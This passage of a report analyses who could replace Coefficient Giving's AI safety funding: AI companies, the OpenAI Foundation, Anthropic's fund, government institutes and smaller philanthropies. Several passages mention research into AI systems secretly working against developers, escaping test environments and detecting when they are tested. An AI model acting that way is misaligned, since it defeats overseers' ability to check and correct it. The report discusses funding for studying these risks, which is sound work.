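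The AI companies would probably replace even less of the funding for work other than technical safety research. That research received only 45% of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025. So even if in-house research were a perfect substitute for outside research, more than half of that money would still have to come from elsewhere.

In-house research is also a poor substitute for an outside group whose job is to check the company. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to contain AI systems that may be working against their developers, helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. TNW reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund mentions a grant of more than $70 million over two years, about the same amount per year. If Coefficient Giving stopped paying, OpenAI could hire Redwood's staff, but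 their investigations would then be internal.

### Safety teams that shrank and grew

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the clearest example of the risk of relying on a company's promises. OpenAI created the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI disbanded it.

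Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and promised to do it. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's members across its other research groups to integrate their work more deeply. That may be a sensible way to organize safety research, but it makes it much harder for outsiders to see whether the company has kept its promise.

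However, Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to continue similar research. When several companies care about safety, if one cuts a program, another can hire its researchers. This would help less if competition pushed all of them to cut at once.

In October 2024, OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. The team's senior adviser, Miles Brundage, left at the same time because he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. Someone in his position needs a funder outside the companies, so changes inside a company can increase demand for philanthropic money.

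Other safety programs have grown. Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team reported growing by more than a third in 2023 and by more than a third again in the first part of 2024. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations that will assess its models and safeguards. ITPro describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
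- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish what it finds.

The assessors can get unreleased versions of models, source code and training data, depending on what an evaluation needs. OpenAI says the agreements deepen its years of work with outside evaluators and support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments. The timing suggests that political pressure contributed to the agreements, but ITPro goes further than what OpenAI wrote by treating it as an admission that pressure forced the company to make them.

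A philanthropist could not buy this kind of access, but an assessor that lost its main grant might be unable to pay the staff needed to use it. OpenAI also made a research agreement with NASK, a Polish state institute, to look for weaknesses in AI systems and strengthen safeguards. The Standard's *OpenAI and Poland NASK collaborate on AI safety research* describes the joint work but gives no sum of money.

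These examples are too few to show whether company safety work is growing overall, but they suggest that if Open Philanthropy withdrew, the field would be more exposed to changes of leadership at two or three companies. An in-house team can lose its computing power in a week, whereas a nonprofit with three years of general support can keep working on a question after its funder loses interest.

### Grants to outside researchers

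The companies' grants would help more directly, because they could go to the same organizations that Coefficient Giving supports, but they are very small by comparison. The table lists programs by AI companies and two of their suppliers. The last column shows roughly the most that each program could provide in a year, and a dash means that the program has no published period.

| Program | Who pays | Total | Period | Most per year |
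|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| AI Safety Fund | Frontier Model Forum members and philanthropists | $10 million or more | Mostly 2024–2025 | About $5 million |
| Multi-agent safety call | Google DeepMind and four partners | Up to $10 million | 1–2 years per project | $10 million |
| Mercor AI Safety Fund | Mercor | $5 million | – | $5 million |
| Research on AI and wellbeing | Anthropic | $5 million | – | $5 million |
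| Computing power for UK research | Nvidia | Worth $250 million | 5 years | Worth $50 million |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its AI Safety Fund is a natural vehicle for joint company funding because it lets competitors share the cost of research that benefits them all, but it started small. Its original budget was just over $10 million, some of which came from philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt. Coefficient Giving committed about that much on an average day in August 2026.

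The fund now seems to be closing. Manifund reports that the fund named its latest grantees in December 2025 and had announced no more by November 1, 2026. The Meridian Institute, which first ran the fund, announced its own closure in June 2025, and the Forum took over. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. The fund would have been an easy place to start if the companies had wanted to build a large shared funder.

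The multi-agent call is for research on what happens when many AI systems interact. Google DeepMind and Google's charitable arm, Google.org, are funding it with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government research agency. Together they are offering up to $10 million. Applications closed in August, and the funders had announced no winners by November 1.

Mercor supplies AI developers with human experts who help train their models. Its $5 million in research funding can cover expenses such as researchers' hours, the use of AI models and the time of experts on Mercor's own platform, so some of the money may benefit Mercor more than the researcher. Applicants must be in the United States or Britain, and the money goes to their institution. The topics are close to Coefficient Giving's interests and include systems that escape from test environments and models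 that can tell when someone is testing them.

Anthropic's $5 million program funds independent research on how AI affects its users' wellbeing, a topic at the edge of AI safety as Coefficient Giving defines it. UA.News reports that Anthropic also gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco around the time of its listing. That is more than the four cash programs in the table combined.

If the three cash programs that still have money to award spent all of it within a year, they would supply $20 million, or 2% of what Coefficient Giving is committing in 2026. Nvidia's offer of free computing power would add the equivalent of another 5%. It could be very useful where computing is a large expense, because organizations could spend more on salaries instead. But the offer is only for research on AI agents in Britain, and it would do little for an organization that already spends most of its budget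 on salaries.

The companies also contribute to the British government's Alignment Project. OpenAI once had a larger program of its own. In December 2023, its Superalignment team announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers, with support from Eric Schmidt, but OpenAI broke up the team five months later. None of these programs offers multi-year general support comparable to what organizations get from Coefficient Giving.

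AI companies might start paying for outside safety assessments if governments required them, just as companies pay for financial audits because the law makes them. This would probably bring in far more money than any voluntary grant program, but the money would go to assessors and would not fund basic research or training.

### The OpenAI Foundation

*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) predicts that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create the world's largest charitable organizations. The OpenAI Foundation was among the richest before any listing. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It also appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation announced that it would initially put $25 billion toward health and AI resilience, its term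 for helping society withstand the risks of AI, but set no deadline.

At that valuation, $1 billion a year is less than 0.8% of the stake. The foundation has spent far less so far. In June 2026 it was finalizing more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, about 0.1% of the stake's value. Manifund's estimate for all of 2026 is $250 million, but no published grant list supports that figure yet.

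Much of that money may not go to the kind of AI safety work that Coefficient Giving's grantees do. AI resilience covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models themselves. If these four areas split the $250 million equally, model safety would get about $62 million, equal to 6% of Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitments, but the actual split could be very different. The foundation also includes AI's economic effects in its resilience agenda, but is developing that work as a separate program.

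The foundation aims to invest more than $1 billion within a year across all its programs. Inside Philanthropy found in September that it had approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million, according to Manifund. The target counts approved agreements, so the money may be paid out much later. To take over Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding, the foundation would have to either spend its entire current target on AI safety or roughly double the target.

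The foundation would also need many more people. Its AI resilience team is led by Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. The foundation described the team as "still small" in August, and by November it had publicly named only two other members. Its 15 vacancies included a program officer for AI model safety, and AI safety groups had no way to apply to it for money.

The OpenAI Foundation's recent appointments, however, suggest that it may fund AI safety research. In September 2026, it announced that Paul Christiano had joined its board. He helped develop the main method of training models from human feedback and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI systems safe. In July, the foundation hired Michael Belinsky, who had led the AI safety science program at Schmidt Sciences. Both know the field well and would not have to learn which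 organizations do good work.

The foundation has also shown it can make flexible grants to many organizations. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 American nonprofits that will share $50 million to spend as they see fit, an average of about $307,000 each. They include arts groups, local news organizations and groups that help people get essential services. If the foundation offered AI safety groups money on similar terms, it could keep many small ones open, but a large one would need grants dozens of times bigger.

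The OpenAI Foundation therefore seems likely to become an important AI safety funder within a few years, and it might grow faster if Coefficient Giving left. But it would probably be no more willing than Anthropic's employees to pay for campaigns to slow AI development.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its fund in October 2026, a month before its shares began trading. The company committed 5% of its stock, which came to 846,840,960 shares. Before the listing, The Straits Times' *Anthropic, Musk outline duelling approaches to AI-era philanthropy* valued the stake at $75 billion to $100 billion, based on a company worth $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. At the November 23 price, it was slightly below that range:

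846.8 million × $87.64 ≈ $74 billion

For comparison, the Gates Foundation has given away a little over $100 billion since 2000. Replacing Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding would take about 1.35% of the Anthropic fund each year, or 27% of the $3.7 billion the fund would give away annually if it spent 5% a year.

The board may also add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund each time the share price rises by half. The next addition could come at $124.50, one and a half times the listing price, according to UA.News. At that price the fund's original shares would be worth about $105 billion, and another 2% would add roughly $42 billion. The board doesn't have to make these additions, and the fund would get none while Anthropic's share price was flat or falling.

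The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, which gives Anthropic a lot of control. A charity has to use its assets for charitable purposes, and its founder can't take them back. The owner of an ordinary company can generally change its purpose or recover its assets, unless the company's own rules prevent this. Anthropic says this form makes it easier to switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. That flexibility is useful, but grantees would have less assurance that the money would still be there in ten years.

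Anthropic owns the fund, so Anthropic's board has the final say unless the fund's rules provide otherwise. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic wants the trustees to have expertise in subjects including AI safety and national security, so they might well favor safety grants. But the founders elect the other three directors and are expected to control a committee that must consent to the appointment or removal of one of the trust's four directors, as Infobae's *Los siete fundadores de Anthropic tendrán la mitad de los votos* (2026) explains. The trust also has no say in daily management or strategy. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the trust has limited power to hold the company to account, because its main remedy is to remove directors. In October, Anthropic promised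 more details about how it would govern the fund.

Anthropic has not ruled out grants for AI safety research, but the main example in its announcement is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. UA.News describes $200 million for studying AI's effects on workers as the fund's first commitment, although Anthropic's announcement describes it as money the company had already promised. The announcement mentions safety research only as work that Anthropic does in-house because it has commercial value.

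That reasoning could support grants to outsiders. If Anthropic keeps commercially useful safety research inside the company, the fund could pay for research that is useful to the public but earns Anthropic nothing, such as tests that work on every company's models or basic theory that may take ten years to produce useful results. This would fit the fund's purpose at least as well as payments to workers would. But Anthropic could also decide that it already does its share for AI safety and that the fund should do something different, which fits its announcement better.

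Anthropic has promised that no shares in the fund will go to lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. The fund could still support research on AI policy, but it could not replace Coefficient Giving as a source of money for groups that lobby for new laws. Anthropic's board could quickly authorize $1 billion a year for outside safety research without raising new money, but a later board could end that funding just as easily.

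## Government safety institutes and research programs

Any large government could afford to replace Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology alone plans to spend £58.5 billion on research and development in the four years to March 2030 (DSIT, 2025). At about $1.33 to the pound, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for AI safety in 2026 is roughly 5% of the department's average annual spending under that plan.

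Several governments run AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and study their risks. The institutes' internal budgets don't fund outside nonprofits, so only the money that governments give to outsiders would directly replace Coefficient Giving's. So far there is little of this money, and most of it comes as short-term grants for defined projects, often open only to universities.

### The case for public money

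Much safety research is a public good, which companies underfund because their competitors benefit too. Governments usually fund public goods with taxes. The US National Science Foundation made a similar argument in June 2026 for AI Forge, a program of university research on making AI more reliable and easier to control. It said that many important national security problems in AI get too little attention because solving them has no immediate commercial use.

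Governments, unlike donors, can also force companies to cooperate. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation and fine a company that refuses. In 2026, the American government used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes.

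Even institutes without such powers can get access that most outside groups lack. Under voluntary arrangements, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on recent models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found.

A fall in AI share prices would also affect public money much less than the new donors' fortunes. Governments can plan several years ahead too. AISI has a planned budget until 2030, further ahead than most nonprofits can count on funding.

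### What the institutes have to spend

AISI is probably the best-funded body of its kind and has recruited over 100 technical staff. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a directorate of DSIT. AISI has no regulatory powers and no statute of its own, so ministers could probably change its priorities without asking Parliament. The table shows, in millions of pounds, the planned budgets of AISI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research in many fields.

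| | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AISI | 66 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| ARIA, all subjects | 184 | 220 | 300 | 300 | 400 |

DSIT based AISI's figures on the cost of maintaining its current operations. Inflation would reduce the value of £60 million each year, so under this plan the institute would have had no spare money to take over anyone else's work.

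In the autumn 2026 Budget, HM Treasury promised AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, but did not say over what period (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If AISI spent the money evenly over the three years from April 2027, its budget would rise to £100 million a year, or about $133 million.

The Treasury's announcement doesn't mention grants to outsiders. Even if AISI gave away the entire £120 million in one year, it would cover only about a sixth of Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitments. The money could also help by creating jobs for people who had lost theirs at nonprofits. At £250,000 a year each for pay, overheads and computing, £40 million a year would employ 160 people. They would work for the government and have to follow its priorities.

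The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is much smaller. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research.

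The center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million by including half of a two-year federal loan. It also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff. No law defines the center's duties, and AI companies don't have to act on its findings. If all the center's money went to nonprofits instead, it would replace 1.5% of Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding.

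Canada started its institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or roughly US$7 million a year. The EU's AI Office has far stronger legal powers than any of these institutes, but it is mainly a regulator. It can hire experts and pay contractors to help it enforce the AI Act, which is different from funding independent organizations so they can stay open.

### Britain's grants to outsiders

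The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its work includes over £15 million in grant funding. Its largest program for outside researchers is the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. The first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000. Researchers can also get computing power and advice from AISI's staff.

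The round was worth about $36 million, or 23% of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety research in 2025. The British program is therefore already a serious funder of that field, but the round equals less than 4% of Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments for 2026.

Only part of the £27 million is public money. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Governments paid less than the remaining £21.4 million, since the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. If these donors were also trying to fill gaps left by Coefficient Giving, they might have less to give to a government program.

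The first round opened on July 30, 2025. The AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to make its decisions 14 to 16 weeks later, by November 19 at the latest, which is quick for a government. Researchers had six weeks to submit an expression of interest, and AISI planned to shortlist applicants within a week. Those shortlisted then had four weeks to develop a full application with help from a research sponsor, and AISI would decide three to five weeks after that. DSIT announced the awards on February 20, 2026, although the winners may have heard earlier.

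The bigger problem is the second round, which DSIT said in February would open in the summer of 2026. AISI now says on its website that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grant programs. An organization that had planned to rely on the second round would have had to find other money within months.

AISI has also run a Challenge Fund with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and nonprofits in Britain and abroad. Applications had to address the institute's priority research areas. They also had to propose research that wouldn't happen without the grant, according to the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*. If Coefficient Giving withdrew, many more projects would meet that condition, so a similar fund could help rescue small ones.

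ARIA might have more room to increase its safety funding, because its total budget will more than double by 2029/30. Its main safety effort is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program that began in 2024 to develop mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. ARIA also supports the Alignment Project and Google DeepMind's call for research on interacting AI systems. A quarter of ARIA's 2029/30 budget would be £100 million, or about $133 million. Spending that much on AI safety would be a major change for an agency that covers many sciences, and it would replace only about 13% of Coefficient Giving's money.

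### AI Forge

AI Forge belongs to NSF and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the American military, and CAISSI helps run it. AI Forge's first three subjects were interpretability, control of AI systems, and robustness against deliberate attacks. A fourth, assurance, covers how to justify trust in a system as conditions change. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists problems such as controlling AI that does its own research and checking scientific results that exceed human expertise. Coefficient Giving's grantees would be familiar with many of these problems.

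A nonprofit called Riverside Research manages the competition. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* explains how a university gets money:

1. The university joins the program's forum and submits a five-page abstract on one of the published problems.
2. A governing council chooses which teams to invite to a pitch day.
3. The teams present their projects, and the council selects the winners.
4. Riverside Research negotiates a contract with each winning university.
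5. The team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

An award in the first cycle could be worth up to $1.5 million, including overhead, with computing costs covered separately. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* had suggested a range from $750,000 to $3 million or more. According to Manifund, the second cycle also offers about $1.5 million over one year, and abstracts are due by November 6, 2026.

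DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to its initial request for information. But in autumn 2026 the program's website listed no active projects or published results, so it is too early to judge how well the research will go.

AI Forge would have to become very large to make up for a withdrawal. To match the $157 million that Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety research in 2025, it would have to make about 105 awards a year at $1.5 million each. GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions, and each can submit one abstract per cycle. With two cycles a year, there would be at most 258 abstracts, so about 40% would have to win. Accepting such a large share would probably mean funding a lot of mediocre work.

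### When a philanthropist brings in the government

An earlier NSF program, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, shows that private donors can draw public money into the field. In 2023, NSF announced $10.9 million through the program, a partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, for foundational research on designing systems that learn from data and are still safe and resilient. The partnership gave Open Philanthropy access to NSF's application process and to university researchers it might not have found alone. NSF could share the cost with a partner that already cared about the subject.

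It is hard to say how much extra public money this produced, because NSF might have funded some of the same research anyway. NSF's interest seems to have lasted, since it is now funding similar subjects with DARPA through AI Forge. But this kind of partnership makes a government program partly dependent on the donor. If Good Ventures withdrew during such a program, NSF would have to increase its own contribution or make fewer awards.

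Government programs also depend on people paid by philanthropists. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. If Redwood had to close, AISI could still ask for his advice, but he might have much less time to give it.

### Who cannot apply

AI Forge accepts lead applications only from American universities and military academies. A university can include outside partners if Riverside Research approves, so a nonprofit might get part of an award. A training program like MATS or a group that writes policy proposals would be very unlikely to get any of the money.

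The nationality rules make this worse, because only American citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers can take part but need approval before the pitch stage. AI safety research is international, and a philanthropist can hire or fund the best person from any country. The Alignment Project is much better in this respect, since its first 60 projects came from eight countries.

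Government grants are also small relative to the budgets of large organizations. Redwood's grant from Coefficient Giving is worth about $35 million a year. The largest Alignment Project award, £1 million, would replace about two weeks of that funding. Redwood could apply for several grants, but each would have its own application, reporting and deadlines, and none would be general support.

Timing is less of a problem with government funding than governments' reputation suggests. AI Forge expects to open a new call every six months and to revise its research problems just as often. A researcher who misses a deadline still has to wait months for the next one, which will come only if the program continues. By comparison, Coefficient Giving confirmed a $160 million grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation, which no government program described here could plausibly have done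 for a new organization.

### When the politics change

Government funding doesn't rely on a single donor, but it can depend heavily on the administration in power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration removed "safety" from its name in June 2025, although its main role stayed more or less the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. Britain had already changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name that February, and such changes do little harm if the work continues.

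Events at the American center in 2026 were far more worrying. In April, the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor resigned within months. In June, the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of AI models. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. As of November, the center still had no permanent leader.

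A separate NIST group, which had about 280 members and advised on how to measure AI safety, also changed direction in May. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST dropped "safety" from its name too and changed its scope to encourage more innovation. An outside organization with American government funding would have to expect similar changes. Good Ventures can also narrow its interests, as it did in 2024, but its leadership doesn't face an election every four years.

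Governments could also give the institutes much more money. One bill in Congress would write the American center's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that current House rules allow. Another draft would authorize $100 million. OpenAI has asked for more funding for the center, and some people think that working closely with the White House could help the center get it. In Britain, techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that the trade association asked the government before the Budget to give AISI more money. With industry support, the institutes have a decent chance of continuing to grow.

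But $100 million would be for the center itself, and Congress would still have to pass the law and then provide the money. A serious AI accident might speed this up, but a nonprofit with six months of money left would be unwise to rely on that.

### Pay and the people who leave

AISI has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so government pay doesn't deter everyone. Access to unreleased models and a chance to influence policy must matter a lot to some researchers. The harder problem is keeping them when a well-funded nonprofit offers more freedom and possibly more money. Resolution says it pays well above the norm at nonprofits and universities, though it can't match the shares that AI companies offer.

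Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist, has since moved to a nonprofit that depends on philanthropy. Paul Christiano was still head of AI safety at the American center in July 2026, before he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Their moves make it harder to assume that governments would absorb the field's best people if private money ran out, though two cases don't prove a trend and both men may have had personal reasons.

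If Coefficient Giving withdrew, AISI would face less competition for staff and might recruit more easily. In the longer run, however, it could have fewer candidates, because philanthropists pay for much of the training that brings people into the field.

### Criticism of the government

Governments are poorly placed to fund critics of their own policies. American federal grants generally can't pay for lobbying, and British government grants exclude paid lobbying too. Both usually allow research that embarrasses ministers, but the researchers may reasonably worry about whether they will get another grant.

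A federal agency is unlikely to pay for a nonprofit's campaign to show that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary, is too weak and that Congress should replace it with a binding law. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that leaving companies to police themselves weakens independent checks on AI. A nonprofit that based its campaign on that argument would be asking for money from the administration that had just chosen the voluntary approach and had stopped its own experts from publishing.

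Some work needs funding from outside government, such as journalism on how the White House sidelined the American center. Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, published one of the most detailed accounts. A British or European agency could conceivably fund reporting on American policy, but it would have little reason to spend its taxpayers' money that way, and the American government would have even less reason to fund it.

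## Smaller philanthropies and the shortage of grantmakers

Eleven smaller philanthropies already fund the kinds of organizations that Coefficient Giving supports, so they would know whom to fund if it withdrew. Manifund's estimates of their 2026 giving add up to $602 million.

But some of the $602 million is Moskovitz's own money, which might disappear along with Coefficient Giving's. The eleven funders also have only about 62 full-time staff working on AI safety, compared with roughly 75 at Coefficient Giving. They could run short of either money or people, and grantmakers disagree about which the field already lacks.

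### What several small funders do better than one

Every grantmaker knows some people and subjects much better than others, so a field with one big funder misses whatever that funder's staff don't notice. Manifund gives grant budgets to people with other jobs and lets them choose the recipients, which is called regranting. It argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is plausible, because a researcher's first few grants can go to people whose work the researcher knows firsthand.

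Manifund's best example is Timaeus, a research group that got its initial funding of $143,000 from four of these regrantors in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant. Manifund calculates that its stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on regranting. That calculation treats a large grant from Coefficient Giving as proof that the early grant was good, which it may not be. The example also shows how much small funders rely on a large one to pay for the organizations they start once those organizations grow.

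Small funders can sometimes replace Open Philanthropy's funding. In October 2023 a Manifund regrantor spent $7,200 on five weeks of work by Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million from funders such as Macroscopic and Longview. But an organization the size of Redwood Research would spend $2 million in about three weeks.

Small funders can also be fast. BlueDot Impact takes an average of five days to decide on grants of up to $20,000, and the GTR AI Safety Fund aims to give applicants a first answer within 21 days. Coefficient Giving promises decisions on its open calls within three months, though it can move much faster on grants it seeks out. Waiting five days instead of three months could determine whether a researcher who had just lost a grant stayed in the field. But the amounts are very small. By November 1, 2026,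 BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200 each.

Finally, a field with many funders can survive the loss of any one of them. Longview, the largest of the eleven, accounts for a third of their expected giving, so the others could carry on without it. This protection depends on the funders having different donors.

### Advisers, pools and one-person funds

Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis account for $400 million of the $602 million. They work in quite different ways.

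Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, designs a giving strategy for each client and recommends grants, so most of the money it moves belongs to clients who can reject its recommendations. It seeks advisory clients who will give at least $1 million a year, and its private funds are open to donors giving over $100,000. One of these funds, the Frontier AI Fund, supported 18 organizations in its first nine months. Longview has also backed American policy advocacy, which it considers underfunded, and newer subjects such as digital sentience. It could grow quickly if its clients wanted to fill a funding gap, because it doesn't need its own endowment.

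Macroscopic is interested in AI welfare, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and preventing AI misuse. Its grants range from $100,000 to $15 million, according to Manifund, so it is one of the few smaller funders that could take over the budget of a medium-sized organization. But it finds most of its grantees itself and doesn't respond to most proposals.

Astralis focuses on Europe and Asia, including China. No single donor dominates its funding, and it hopes to grant $100 million in 2027. It takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, so Anthropic's newly rich staff could not fund the field through it.

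The rest are smaller and more specialized:

- JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023. It has about one full-time employee and has made more than 150 grants.
- Schmidt Sciences mainly funds academic research. Besides its joint call with Google DeepMind, it closed two calls for AI safety proposals in 2026 but had announced no winners from them by November 1.
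- The GTR fund supports individuals and young organizations, with no restriction on country. Jan Beckers has promised it €50 million over three to seven years, which is €7–17 million a year.
- Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and anyone can post a proposal on its website for donors to fund directly.

### Combining the judgments of several evaluators

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has found a way to give away tens of millions of dollars with hardly any permanent grantmakers. It recruits part-time evaluators for each round and combines their opinions with software. The fund calls this the S-Process, short for "simulation process". Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with 12 evaluators and one donor, Jaan Tallinn. In outline, it works like this:

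1. For each application, an evaluator estimates how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. This estimate is called a marginal utility function, and it usually falls as the applicant gets more money.
2. Tallinn makes similar estimates for the evaluators, to show how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
3. The software uses both sets of estimates to simulate how the money would be divided.
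4. The evaluators discuss the applications and adjust their estimates, and Tallinn makes the final decisions.

Suppose two evaluators each direct $300,000. One thinks a theory group's first $200,000 would do more good than anything else on the list, but that further money would do little, and she ranks a policy group second. The other thinks the theory group is worthless. The theory group still gets $200,000 from the first evaluator, and her remaining $100,000 goes to the policy group. If the policy group already had all the money it could use, her $100,000 would go to her third choice.

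This method favors applicants that one evaluator rates very highly over those that every evaluator finds acceptable. In 2025, SFF recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations, and 97% of it came from the three evaluators in one of the round's three tracks. To help applicants that many evaluators find acceptable, SFF adds an imaginary evaluator whose estimates are the average of everyone else's. This imaginary evaluator accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a research nonprofit.

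A single enthusiastic evaluator can also get money for a project that the others consider harmful. Perhaps partly for this reason, Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process, reserves the right to refuse grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) says the company asked nine outside organizations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. The company had mistakenly told evaluators that this panel could veto grants. In September 2026, its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted that the process had caused confusion and delays, and that the company had not made some of the grants its evaluators recommended.

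The Survival and Flourishing Fund says a full grant round takes six to eight months, which would be too slow for an organization in trouble. The fund also has about 40 people who can approve smaller "speculation grants" between rounds, and most recipients get the money within a month of approval. These grantmakers have a combined budget of about $20 million, or 2% of what Coefficient Giving is committing to AI safety in 2026.

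Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the S-Process, launched Lightcone Commons, a version for several donors, in July 2026. Mowshowitz, who has been an SFF evaluator four times, explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that anyone giving away at least $100,000 in the year can take part and bring their own evaluators. The service charges 5% on top of grants and expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. It could be very useful to a new donor who has money but no staff.

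### Moskovitz's money in other people's funds

SFF recommended $63.13 million in its 2026 main round, almost twice the $34.33 million it recommended in 2025, when Tallinn was the only donor. All the growth came from Moskovitz, who supplied $29.03 million, or 46% of the 2026 total. Tallinn supplied the other $34.10 million, slightly less than the year before.

The evaluators, not Coefficient Giving's staff, recommended how to spend Moskovitz's share, so a group that Coefficient Giving had turned down could still get some of his money. SFF might receive more if he and Tuna reduced Coefficient Giving's AI budget because they wanted different grantmakers, but it could lose nearly half of its main round if they wanted to spend less on AI safety altogether.

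Lightcone Commons may depend on Moskovitz even more than his contribution suggests. Its launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, tentatively listed about $5 million from Moskovitz and $10 million from Tallinn, on the condition that other donors also gave $10 million. According to Manifund, the other listed donors planned to give at least $9.3 million in total. Without Moskovitz, they might have fallen just short of meeting Tallinn's condition. The round has since grown far beyond these figures, but Lightcone Commons has not published how much each donor gave.

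A donor's departure from Lightcone Commons affects even projects that the donor never funded, because donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to how much they are giving away. If Tallinn gives $10 million and Moskovitz $5 million, and both want to fund a $300,000 project, Tallinn pays $200,000 and Moskovitz $100,000. If Moskovitz left, Tallinn would have to pay the full $300,000 and would have $100,000 less for his other choices.

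The table starts with Manifund's total for the eleven funders. The first four deductions remove money that comes from Moskovitz or Coefficient Giving, or that Manifund counts twice. The last three replace optimistic estimates with more cautious ones. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Adjustment | Deducted | Remaining |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected giving in 2026 | – | 602 |
| Moskovitz's share of the SFF main round | 29 | 573 |
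| Moskovitz's listed share of the first Lightcone Commons round | 5 | 568 |
| BlueDot Impact's grants, partly from Coefficient Giving's money | 11 | 557 |
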